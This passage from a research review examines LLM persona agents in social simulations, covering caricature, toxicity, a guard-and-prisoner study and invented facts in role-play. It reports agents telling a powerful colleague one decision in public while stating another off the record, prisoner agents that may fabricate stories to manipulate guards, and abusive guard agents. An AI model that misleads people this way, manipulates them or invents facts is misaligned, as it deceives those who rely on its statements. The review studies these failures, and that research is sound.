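*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), a University of Amsterdam study, varied the persona and held everything else fixed. The researchers based the personas on respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. Besides age, work and hobbies, a full persona contained three layers of partisanship: how the person voted, their party affiliation and its strength, and the people and groups they loved or hated. The researchers removed these layers one by one. Even the barest version kept a general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues the respondent cared about.

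Before any interaction, the agents rated both parties on the survey's scale from 0 to 100. With full personas, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than among the people they represented. Removing the love and hate lists narrowed the gap to the survey's value, and removing more of the persona took it below that. The agents' judgments of character changed only when the party statement was also removed. Until then, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats.

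Michailidis and colleagues then placed 500 agents on an imitation of Twitter for 5,000 steps, with ten runs of each version. Almost no agents with full personas followed anyone from the other party. On the real platform, 21.5 per cent of ties in a network of US legislators crossed party lines. Among users who followed politicians in 2012, 33 per cent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 per cent of conservatives followed liberals. Removing the lists and the party statement from the personas brought the share of cross-party ties in the simulation closer to these figures. Removing the same statements only from the biographies that agents showed each other changed little, so the segregation came mainly from each agent's private instructions. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, had already found this in gpt-4o-mini,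 and the larger study found it in three further models.

These results support the idea that a few marked statements crowd out the rest of a person, but they also correct it, because the amount of detail made no difference. When the researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, political division did not change. As the researchers removed the political statements, soccer began to divide the network, though never as deeply as politics had. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into personas. A survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, and the persona turns every answer into an instruction that always applies.

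The researchers' conversion rule accounts for some of the exaggeration. It turned any rating of 90 or more into "love" and any rating of 10 or less into "hate", so the wording was already stronger than some of the original ratings. No version matched all the human figures at once. With all three layers removed, 46 per cent of Democratic agents said they would follow a Republican, compared with the 33 per cent observed on Twitter. These benchmarks are also rough, because legislators and people who follow politicians are unusual users.

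Toxicity appears to depend on more than a persona's politics. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated copy of Voat, a forum similar to Reddit, where average toxicity was 0.143, compared with 0.119 on the real site. Making the personas neutral cut toxicity by 46.7 per cent, while removing only their politics changed it little. The designers gave some agents a "moderately toxic" disposition, and these were the most toxic.

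### Caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defined caricature in measurable terms two years before Nudo and colleagues' study. A simulated person is a caricature if the text is recognizably theirs (individuation) and overstates their defining characteristics at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers for 15 personas, with 100 outputs for each pairing of persona and topic.

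To test individuation, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a persona's comments from those of plain "a person" on the same topic. For exaggeration they placed each text on a scale between words typical of the topic and words typical of the persona:

*exaggeration = (x − a) / (b − a)*

Here *x* is the average position of the persona's comments on the topic, *a* is that of comments by "a person" on the same topic, and *b* is that of the persona's comments when given no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as "a person" would, and a score of 1 means that it writes as it does without a topic. When asked about computers and electronics, GPT-4's "nonbinary person" wrote mostly about identity and activism.

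On the forum, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. This fits the salience account, because a model is likely to treat these labels as the most telling fact about a person. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than narrower questions. Making the topic more specific therefore reduces exaggeration, although adding partisan detail to the persona can increase it.

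Cheng and colleagues compared the model only with itself, so their score cannot show that a persona is more exaggerated than real people. The score also misses stereotypes that fit the topic. For example, GPT-4's "woman" persona scored low even though one of its comments was a stereotypical, delighted review of a vacuum cleaner.

### Personas that a model has written

Many simulations need more characters than anyone has time to write, so their designers let a language model invent the details. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models. They started with age, sex, race and state from census data, then had the models add facts such as income and occupation, then traits and political views, and finally a free description of the person's life.

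The simulated opinions moved further left as the models wrote more of each persona. In one simulation of the 2024 election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes. Democrats won every state when the personas were free-form descriptions, while the personas with only census data came closest to the real result. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift. Outside politics, as the models wrote more, the personas also became more likely to favor the humanities and greener but more expensive cars, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

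More detail again made the simulation worse, but "generative exaggeration" is a poor name for this effect because the personas did not copy particular people whose traits could be exaggerated. The added text was pleasant, full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think this positive, emotional tone helps to explain the skewed answers. A simulated town populated with these personas would probably start out kinder than a real one, whereas past posts had the opposite effect on the Google agents.

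Adding detail about the user to the prompt can also help, depending on its form. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained a classifier to spot generated replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A written description of the user did not make the replies harder to spot and sometimes made them easier. Ten of the user's own posts lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 per cent, and relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Nudo and colleagues likewise found that past posts brought the agents' range of vocabulary closer to the humans'. But a prompt can evidently make an agent sound more like a person while leaving its hostility at the wrong level. Toxicity remained one of the features that distinguished generated text from human text, and on X and Reddit it became more important once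 the other differences had shrunk.

Long personas may add less information than they seem to. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a test of "digital twins", agents built from individual people's survey answers. A full persona predicted a person's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for just 14 demographic facts. The twins also varied less from one another than the humans did on 154 of 164 outcomes.

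### Faithful copies of hostile people

Accurate imitation requires some of the toxicity in Nudo and colleagues' few-shot agents. When a user had written insults, the agent's prompt contained insults, and a polite agent would have imitated that user poorly. A more faithful simulation of an abusive person must therefore override some of the model's safety training, and better technique cannot remove this conflict between fidelity and safety.

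An agent can also exaggerate the toxicity of the user it imitates. If a user's replies were toxic 20 per cent of the time, a default model's 1 per cent and the agent's 28 per cent, the persona would add 27 percentage points. Of these, 19 would match the user's own toxicity and 8 would be exaggeration. Removing the 8 points would make the agent both safer and more accurate, but any further reduction would improve safety while making the imitation less accurate.

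An average over many users can hide both faults. If one agent portrays a courteous user as rude and another portrays an abusive user as courteous, the group's rate of rudeness may still match the human rate, even though neither agent imitates its user accurately. The Google models exceed the human rate of 5 per cent, which shows exaggeration across the group, but separating the two faults for one person requires many replies from both that person and the agent.

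In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce human biases and unpleasant traits, and they warn that such models could become manipulative or toxic outside research. They also found that a model used as a judge tended to confuse accurate imitation with niceness. One character was supposed to blame outsiders defensively and did so, but the judge gave it 5 out of 100, citing its lack of empathy. When the judge answered narrow questions, such as whether the character blamed outside causes for a failure, its scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of human experts, compared with 0.43 and 0.61 for two overall ratings.

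## A guard and a prisoner: persuasion and abuse between two agents

The agents that imitated X users replied to posts but never had to respond to an answer. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025) had two agents talk to each other, one as a prison guard and the other as a prisoner who wanted something from the guard. They took the setting from the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had college students play guards and prisoners and ended the study after guards abused prisoners. Psychologists still argue over that experiment, but Campedelli and colleagues used it only as an example of a strict hierarchy and did not claim to reproduce human behavior.

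Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) first ran 2,000 conversations on five openly available models. A later version of their study added OpenAI's GPT-4.1, bringing the total to 2,400 conversations on six models.

### The prompts

Both agents' prompts contained a description of a prison and instructions to speak in the first person, address only each other and leave out narration. Each agent also had private instructions that specified its role, its goal and, in most cases, its personality.

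| | Guard | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile version | Abusive: merciless, and ready to humiliate the prisoner if needed | Rebellious: strategic, and defiant if the guard ignores its needs |
| Mild version | Respectful: humane and law-abiding | Peaceful: obedient, but strategic if the guard ignores its needs |
| Blank version | No text | No text |
| Goal | Keep control and avoid rebellion and insubordination | Get an extra hour in the yard, or persuade the guard to allow an escape |

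Campedelli and colleagues ran five of the nine possible pairings. Abusive and respectful guards each met both rebellious and peaceful prisoners, while blank guards met only blank prisoners.

Each of two further passages appeared in half of the prompts. One warned that the conversation might become toxic or abusive. The other told the agents that researchers were replicating the Stanford Prison Experiment and might shut it down if the agents behaved indecently. With two goals, this made 40 scenarios per model, each run ten times. In each run, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. Nobody moderated the conversations, and the threatened shutdown existed only as text in the prompt.

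### Agents that swapped roles

Many conversations failed because an agent spoke as the other character or wrote both sides of the dialogue in one turn. In the 2024 version, this happened in 90.5 per cent of conversations with Mistral, 72.75 per cent with Mixtral, 37 per cent with Orca2, 13.25 per cent with Llama 3 and 1.5 per cent with Command-r. *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an article from FBK, the Italian research institute where several of the researchers work, gives the example of a guard who asks to be released.

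Campedelli and colleagues connect these failures with persona drift, but in the Mistral conversation they print, the failure began with the guard's first message. The prompt asked for one character's lines, and the model wrote dialogue for two. In the guard's second message, the prisoner served out the sentence and went home. Software could prevent some of these failures by cutting off a message where the other speaker's name appears, though this would not help when the guard simply talks like a prisoner.

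The researchers dropped all conversations from Mistral and Mixtral, including 147 without such faults. In the 2024 version they also removed 207 failed conversations from the other three models, leaving 993 of the original 2,000. The larger version kept four models and 1,600 conversations. The results therefore apply to models that can usually hold a role for 19 messages.

Removing failed conversations could also distort the comparison between personalities. The failure rates hardly differed between the two goals, but the published breakdown does not cover personalities. If Orca2 swapped roles more often when the guard was abusive, the remaining abusive guards would be an unrepresentative sample. The discarded text also included abuse, such as the guard in the Mistral example calling the prisoner a "little worm".

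### What the prisoner obtained

Thirteen researchers read the conversations and recorded whether the prisoner reached its goal. They didn't know which model or personalities had produced a conversation. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements, which affected between 18.5 and 32 per cent of outcomes depending on the model. These are the 2024 results, as shares of the conversations that did not fail:

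| Model | Yard time granted | Escape granted | Escape never requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5.0% | 68.1% |
| Orca2 | 23.0% | 6.5% | 47.9% |

"Granted" is generous, because the annotators also counted a conditional offer, such as a guard's promise to ask a supervisor about the prisoner's release.

Few prisoners escaped, mainly because few asked to. Llama 3's percentages correspond to about 16 requests in 177 conversations, 6 of which won some concession. In an interview with FBK, Campedelli describes the models' approach as almost a cost-benefit calculation, with an hour in the yard as the reasonable request. Safety training may also be a reason, since a model trained not to help with crimes might avoid planning an escape even in fiction.

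The researchers then estimated what affected success among prisoners that asked. In the 2024 version, the odds of success were 9.3 times as high for yard time as for escape. FBK gives a factor of 35 for the larger sample. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if this is also a ratio of odds, the success rate would have risen by less than a factor of 35. For example, it could have risen from 9 to 78 per cent.

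The guard's personality also affected the prisoner's odds of success. Compared with the blank pairing, a respectful guard roughly tripled the odds for a peaceful prisoner and nearly doubled them for a rebellious one. An abusive guard cut the odds by more than three-quarters with either prisoner, and by 91 per cent in the larger sample.

### Bargaining or manipulation

The annotators recorded only whether the guard gave in. A prisoner who got an extra hour outdoors by lying about an illness would therefore count as the same kind of success as one who argued honestly that exercise is good for its health.

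The timing is slightly better evidence for bargaining. Of the successful requests for yard time, 87 per cent with Llama 3 and 84 per cent with Command-r were granted within the prisoner's first three messages, which means few guards gave in after long nagging. The success with respectful guards could support either interpretation, because a respectful guard may be more willing to listen to good reasons but also easier to exploit.

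Emotional appeals are harder to classify. One discarded Mixtral conversation included a stage direction that the prisoner might tell personal stories, show remorse and appeal to the guard's compassion. The prompts gave the prisoner no past, so any such story would be invented. If the prisoner invents a sick mother and the guard grants the hour because of her, the story is both fabricated and manipulative.

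Someone would have to label the prisoner's individual messages to find out how often this happened. *PRISON*, a framework for testing language models in crime scenarios, scores false statements, psychological manipulation and emotional disguise separately. Similar scores would distinguish a prisoner who lies from one who argues well.

### How the guard's personality changed the level of abuse

Campedelli and colleagues measured anti-social behavior by scoring each message for toxicity with a classifier called ToxiGen-RoBERTa, and for harassment and violence with OpenAI's moderation tool. For each measure, they calculated the average score and the share of messages that scored above 0.5, both for the whole conversation and for each agent. Violence was rarer than harassment, but the three measures showed similar patterns. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference to any of them.

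The 2024 version estimates how much each personality changed the share of toxic messages compared with a blank personality. An abusive guard raised it by 25.3 percentage points and a respectful guard lowered it by 12.4. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10.2 points and a peaceful one by 2.6. FBK repeats the guard figures, as 25 and 12, for the larger sample.

These four numbers are less informative than they look. Since blank guards met only blank prisoners, no conversation shows what happens when just one agent has a personality. The data therefore can't divide the effect of a pairing between the guard and the prisoner. Adding five points to both guard figures and subtracting five from both prisoner figures would fit the conversations equally well. The guard figures add up to 12.9 and the prisoner figures to 12.8, which suggests that the statistical software chose the split by a default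 rule. But the total for each pairing does not depend on that choice:

| Guard | Prisoner | Change in toxic messages from the blank pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Rebellious | +35.5 points |
| Abusive | Peaceful | +27.9 points |
| Respectful | Rebellious | −2.2 points |
| Respectful | Peaceful | −9.8 points |

By these estimates, replacing a respectful guard with an abusive one adds 37.7 points, while replacing a peaceful prisoner with a rebellious one adds 7.6, so the guard's personality did matter much more. Campedelli and colleagues also suggest that a submissive prisoner may encourage abuse, because toxicity was higher with a peaceful prisoner than with a blank one. But that comparison depends on the arbitrary split, so the estimate does not support their suggestion.

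The abusive guard's effect comes mostly from the model following its prompt, which told the guard not to hesitate to abuse the prisoner. The same was true of the "a terrible person" persona in the ChatGPT study. More interestingly, a peaceful prisoner did not make an abusive guard less abusive, and a rebellious prisoner did not provoke a respectful guard into harassment.

Abuse usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined, so the growth term from the first section was mostly zero or negative. The researchers tested whether one agent's toxicity helped to predict the other's next message, and found a significant link in at most 25 per cent of conversations in any scenario. They conclude that the agents did not react to each other's hostility. But with only nine or ten messages from each agent, such a test would miss many real reactions, and 25 per cent is well above the 5 per cent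 expected by chance.

### Abuse without a personality

The most cited finding is that toxic messages also appeared when both personalities were blank. FBK concludes that assigning a position of power can be enough to generate toxic behavior. In the 2024 estimates, the toxic share for the respectful guard and peaceful prisoner was 9.8 points lower than for the blank pairing. Since a share can't be negative, at least about one in ten messages in the blank pairing must have counted as toxic.

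Even with a blank personality, the guard had more than a role, because its prompt still placed it in a prison and told it to prevent rebellion and insubordination. That instruction presents the prisoner as a likely troublemaker before either agent has spoken. Three-quarters of the blank conversations also included the warning about abuse, the passage about the Stanford experiment, or both. These passages had little effect on average across all the pairings, but they may have affected blank agents more, because their prompts contained less other information.

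The study would also need a similar conversation between equals, such as two cellmates, to attribute the abuse to power. Without that comparison, the prison setting could be causing the abuse, or the classifier could be reacting to the way people talk in prisons. A pure classifier error is less likely because the moderation tool also found harassment in the blank conversations.

Over the course of the blank conversations, the guard was not consistently more toxic than the prisoner, though it should have been if power were the main cause of the abuse. Toxicity also varied widely between conversations, especially when the prisoner failed to persuade the guard or never made its request. The blank condition is therefore good evidence that these models can become abusive without a hostile personality in the prompt, but weak evidence that authority makes them abusive.

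### Whether the models recognized the experiment

The text used to train language models includes many accounts of the Stanford Prison Experiment and how it ended. A model that recognizes the setup may write a cruel guard because those accounts describe one. The abuse would then be better evidence of what the model learned about a famous study than of how it behaves in hierarchies.

Half of the prompts named the experiment, which partly tests this objection. If the models were abusive because they recognized the experiment, naming it should have increased the abuse, but it had only a minor effect. The passage that named it also threatened to end the experiment over indecent behavior, and this threat may have offset any increase. The models may also have recognized the experiment without the name, from the guard, the prisoner and the talk of rebellion.

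*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran a cleaner version of this test on a different experiment. In Solomon Asch's conformity study, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. When Bose presented this as a routine group task, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt named the Asch conformity experiment, the model followed the majority 83.3 per cent of the time, and in some answers it gave the correct length before switching to the majority's answer. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it followed the majority 39.2 per cent of the time.

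Two Llama models stayed near zero whether or not the prompt named the experiment. This fits the small effect of naming in the prison study, where one of the models was an older Llama, but it isn't evidence about GPT-4.1. Recognition also doesn't explain every result, since a starting number influenced gpt-oss-120B's estimates of unfamiliar quantities with or without a label. Bose also points out that the name may work as an instruction, since "conformity experiment" implies that the model should conform.

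The problem extends well beyond prison simulations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations, proposes six conditions that a simulation should meet before anyone treats it as evidence about human societies: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and comparison with human data. Only 14 of the simulations met all six. Unawareness means that the agents don't know what the study is testing. The auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in a smaller pilot.

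A model that can name an experiment when asked may not have thought of it while playing a character, so the auditors repeated some experiments without the giveaway details. One experiment tested a theory about friends and enemies in groups of three, which predicts, for example, that two friends will share enemies. In the original version, the prompt listed everyone's relationships, and 60.7 per cent of the groups matched the theory, which agents often cited in their reasoning. The share fell to 34.4 per cent when agents had varied profiles and had to work out the relationships from conversation.

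Under these principles, half of the prison conversations fail the unawareness condition because their prompts name the experiment. The minimal-control condition rules out instructions that produce the expected result. Assigning a hostile personality is acceptable for studying how hostile guards behave, but it cannot show that ordinary guards turn hostile, and only the blank pairing is relevant to that question.

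The principles do not apply to research that is only about how groups of machines behave, which is how Campedelli and colleagues describe their work. The objection still matters to their argument, because they want to anticipate how agents will treat each other at work. If a model was re-enacting a famous prison, its abuse may not carry over to an agent that supervises other agents in an office. A better test would use an unfamiliar hierarchy with invented job titles, similar to Bose's invented symbols.

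### What agents say off the record

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) studied unequal relationships that do not come from a famous experiment. They also ran the same roles with and without a reason for one agent to defer to the other, a comparison the prison study lacks.

Two agents driven by the same model spent five rounds discussing whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript, and their roles inclined them to opposite sides. In some runs, the prompt added a fact that made it harder for one agent to disagree openly, such as a past favor or a future grant that depended on the other agent. In other runs, it added facts that encouraged both agents to keep to their roles. No prompt told an agent to agree, persuade or deceive.

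On each agent's turn, the model produced a public statement and one it was told would remain confidential. Only the public statement entered the agents' shared conversation. Over 750 runs with ten models, the two statements from the agent under pressure supported different decisions 39.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 2.8 per cent without the added facts and 0.5 per cent with facts that supported the agent's role.

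The models differed greatly. When the pressure came from an expected future benefit or cost, five of them gave these results:

| Model | Agreed with the other agent in public | Agreed off the record | Public and private decisions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
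| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent than most models, but it also conceded in about a third of its public statements and usually did the same in private. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the other agent more often in private than in public, so an agent whose public and private statements differ is not always flattering the other in public.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential answers as the model's real beliefs. A promise of confidentiality may prompt a confession because characters in fiction often confess when they are alone, so the private and public statements may both be performances. But confidentiality alone can't explain the results, because agents with no reason to defer gave nearly identical decisions in both settings.

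The researchers also distinguish this behavior from covert deception, since the prompts set no hidden goal. An agent that gives in to a more powerful colleague is not manipulating that colleague, but it can still mislead others who rely on its endorsement. In the promotion scenario, one agent said off the record that it had sided with the committee partly to honor its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence for the promotion insufficient. Anyone who read only the public conversation would have thought its support was sincere.

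## Smallville and the invention of facts in role-play

The prisoner in the prison study had no past in its prompt, so the model would have had to invent any family it mentioned. The agents in Smallville, the town in *Generative Agents*, started with a past, and a program recorded what happened to them afterwards. Researchers can use that record to distinguish what the agents remembered from what they made up.

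Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph for each of the 25 agents, covering its occupation and relationships. John Lin's paragraph describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and thinks his neighbor Sam Moore is kind. The program split each paragraph at the semicolons and stored every phrase as a memory. It then added whatever the agent perceived, did or planned to that same list of memories. To choose which memories to include in the prompt, it scored them all for recency, importance and relevance, whether they described the agent's character or its experiences.

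The underlying model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, wrote general conclusions two or three times a day. It first read the latest 100 memories and proposed three questions about them, such as what a student named Klaus Mueller was passionate about. The program then retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model wrote conclusions that cited them by number. Conclusions could build on earlier ones, and they affected the agents' choices. When an interviewer asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version without conclusions named the dormitory neighbor he passed most often, while the full version named Maria, who shared his interest in research.

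### What the agents invented

Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news in the town, ran it for two simulated days and then interviewed the agents. Eight agents knew that Sam was running for mayor and thirteen knew about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, and none had invented this knowledge. The researchers also asked every agent whether it knew each of the others. In six of 453 answers (1.3 per cent), the agent claimed an acquaintance that had no basis in its memory.

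That rate is low partly because the question was narrow. The 453 were probably the "yes" answers, since 222 pairs of agents knew each other by the end, which accounts for 444 of them. An agent that says yes about someone it has met is correct, regardless of what else it says.

The more interesting inventions were in these additions, for which Park and colleagues give no rate. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, because the model had given him the career of the eighteenth-century economist with the same name. In the sample dialogues, John may also have invented Tom's vote. He told a visitor that he, Yuriko and Tom had all agreed to vote for Sam, but in a different conversation Tom said that he disliked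 Sam and thought him out of touch. Tom may instead have changed his mind.

Agents also made the opposite mistake. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy.

One hundred people ranked the agents' interview answers by how believable they were. They ranked the full system's answers above those from versions with parts of the memory removed and those written by crowdworkers. This ranking is weak evidence of accuracy, because a confident extra detail can make an answer more believable.

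### Polite to a fault

Park and colleagues found the agents too formal and too cooperative, and attribute this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Hostility was not among the recurring problems they describe. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it was good talking to him as always. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely refused, although the ideas didn't suit her character. Eventually she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature.

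Isabella drifted from her persona towards the interests of the agents around her. A persona, a long memory and the company of other agents are evidently not enough to make a society hostile. However, the test was easy because the run lasted only two days, the biographies were friendly, and nobody had given the agents a reason to fight. Nobody measured the toxicity of what they said, either.

Agreeableness may even help invented facts persist, because an agent that seldom contradicts anyone is unlikely to question a friend's made-up announcement.

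### Filling the gaps in a role

People expect a cardiologist to quote figures and guidelines, but a prompt that assigns a model that role contains none. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested whether such roles lead models to invent facts. They took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, and ran each request with and without the role on eight models. A judge model then checked the answers for unsupported statistics, citations, institutions and similar details.

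Playing a role made six of the eight models slightly worse by this measure. Changes across the eight ranged from a loss of 2.45 percentage points to a gain of 0.91. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3 per cent of the answers given in a role failed the check, most often because of an unsupported statistic. The average loss disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length. Roles apparently lead to more invention because they make models write longer answers, which have more room for unsupported details. The judge did not look anything up, so some of these details may have been true.

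Expert roles also fail to make answers more accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. They scored 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 with the shortest expert persona and 66.3 with the longest. In one example, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when answering as a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona text shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, though they did not test this directly.

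The same personas improved tone and format in several kinds of writing, which makes the errors harder to notice. The loss of accuracy is small compared with the 33 per cent drop that Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 for a physically disabled persona, but it comes from a role that users choose hoping for better answers.

### Knowledge the character should not have

Yuriko's mistake about Adam Smith came from too much knowledge. *Character-LLM* (2023) calls this problem character hallucination, in which an agent expresses knowledge at odds with its character's identity or era. A true statement can therefore be a failure, as when an agent playing Julius Caesar accurately describes a real film. Giving the model more information, the usual remedy for hallucination, does not help here. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) points out that the character should instead show ignorance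 or decline to answer. The problem also arises within a single story. *TimeChara* (2024) tested characters such as Harry Potter at fixed points in their stories and found that even GPT-4o had significant trouble keeping to what the characters could know at the time.

Models often indicate that a character would not know of something, yet still answer factual questions about it in character. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. They asked whether each character knew of something outside its time or world and, in a separate set of questions, asked for facts about the same thing, with an option to decline.

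| Model | Recognized the character's limit | Declined to answer beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the failure because they look like an exam and four of the five options are answers. A character can show confusion more easily in conversation.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, avoided this problem by letting characters speak freely. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model sees the Spanish sentence along with a record of the languages the character knows. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, which allows a correction for lucky guesses:

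*net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact*

If a model ignores the hidden sentence and guesses, the two shares should be about equal and net use should be close to zero. Across 11 open models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech the character could not hear. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive. Characters also used private messages they had not received and actions they had not seen.

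Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked such facts in the main tests. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leakage was 26 points when the prompt listed only the character's languages but fell to 3 with more reasoning effort. Good behavior could depend on trivial details of the prompt. Changing only the layout of the scene description raised the net use of unheard speech by the open model Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points.

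A leaked fact appears in the simulation's records, so it is not fabrication in the sense used so far. But the model does invent the character's access to the fact, as when a character reports a conversation it could not hear. The leak stopped completely when Zhang gave the model only what the character could observe. Smallville's program already did much the same by sending each agent only the events within its visual range. This protects the neighbors' secrets, but it cannot remove what the model learned about Adam Smith in training.

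### An invented announcement becomes a memory

Isabella's false remark about Sam's announcement came up in an interview. Suppose she had made it to Tom in the café. The program would have stored the conversation in both agents' memories, and the next day John might ask Tom about the election. The following invented values show how Tom's memories could then compete for a place in the prompt:

| Tom's memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Total score |
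|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella said Sam will make an announcement | 20 | 6 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Sam said he is running for mayor | 40 | 7 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| Tom restocked the shelves | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

After rescaling, Isabella's remark gets 0.49 for recency, 0.83 for importance and 0.92 for relevance, which add up to 2.24. The false remark ranks above Tom's real conversation with Sam because it is more recent. The score does not depend on whether a memory is true, or on whether the agent saw the event or only heard about it.

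Tom tells John that Sam is about to make an announcement. John stores this and later mentions it to Isabella, who invented it but now hears it as news from someone else. The model may then generate the conclusion that Sam's campaign is gaining momentum. The program would link this conclusion to the memories behind it, but those memories would record only a conversation.

Park and colleagues' check would also miss the error, because John's memory contains a conversation in which he heard the news. The check worked for the party and the candidacy because the researchers had planted both and knew they were real. To verify other claims, someone must trace each one back to its first speaker and examine what that agent's memory contained at the time.

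Retrieval can also fail by returning only half of a memory. When an interviewer asked Tom about the party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved their plan to talk but not the invitation. If Tom had told another guest that he wasn't sure about the party, that guest would have stored his doubt too.

The experimental evidence for such loops is indirect. In Ji and colleagues' study, the score for avoiding unsupported details fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns in four Qwen models, and had not recovered by the fifth. Each score covered the whole conversation so far, so an early invention could keep lowering it even if the model never repeated it. Zhang found that characters still used forbidden facts after four unrelated exchanges, and that these facts changed where the characters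 chose to search. Neither experiment put a false statement into an agent's long-term memory to see whether it returned days later. Park and colleagues leave to future research the risk that someone could deliberately talk an agent into remembering an event that never happened.

### Personas with a side to defend

Nora's claim about the bakery served her campaign against longer opening hours. Motivated reasoning is people's tendency to interpret evidence in favor of a conclusion they want, and several studies have looked for a similar tendency in models with partisan roles.

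Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had models summarize 200 Swiss court rulings as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. Another model compared o1's summaries with neutral ones by experts and rated their bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out. Such omissions can make a summary misleading even if everything in it is true. Summaries written as a judge averaged 6.48, while those written as a prosecutor scored 0.15 higher and those written as a lawyer for one side about half a point higher. The difference was consistent but small, and much of it is explained by the prompts, which told the lawyers for one side to present arguments for their client and rebut the other side. The high score for judges also suggests that the rating mostly captured ordinary omissions.

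A better test leaves the bias out of the instructions. In one experiment in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) gave agents political preferences and asked them to recognize meaningless sentence patterns. The agents saw each source's accuracy and politics before choosing which to consult. When the choice was between a source that shared their politics and was right half the time and an opponent who was right 80 per cent of the time, they preferred the first in at least 70 per cent of cases. Politics had no bearing on the task, so this looks more like motivated reasoning than the lawyers' summaries do.

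Borah and colleagues also had groups of four agents from the same party judge whether news items were true. The agents became less accurate after talking to each other. In one round of the discussion they were told to convince one another, which may explain some of the decline. The researchers tried remedies that included mixing the two parties and reminding agents about accuracy, and the best ones reduced the spread of misinformation by up to 37 per cent. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple partisan personas still polarized which political messages models endorsed.

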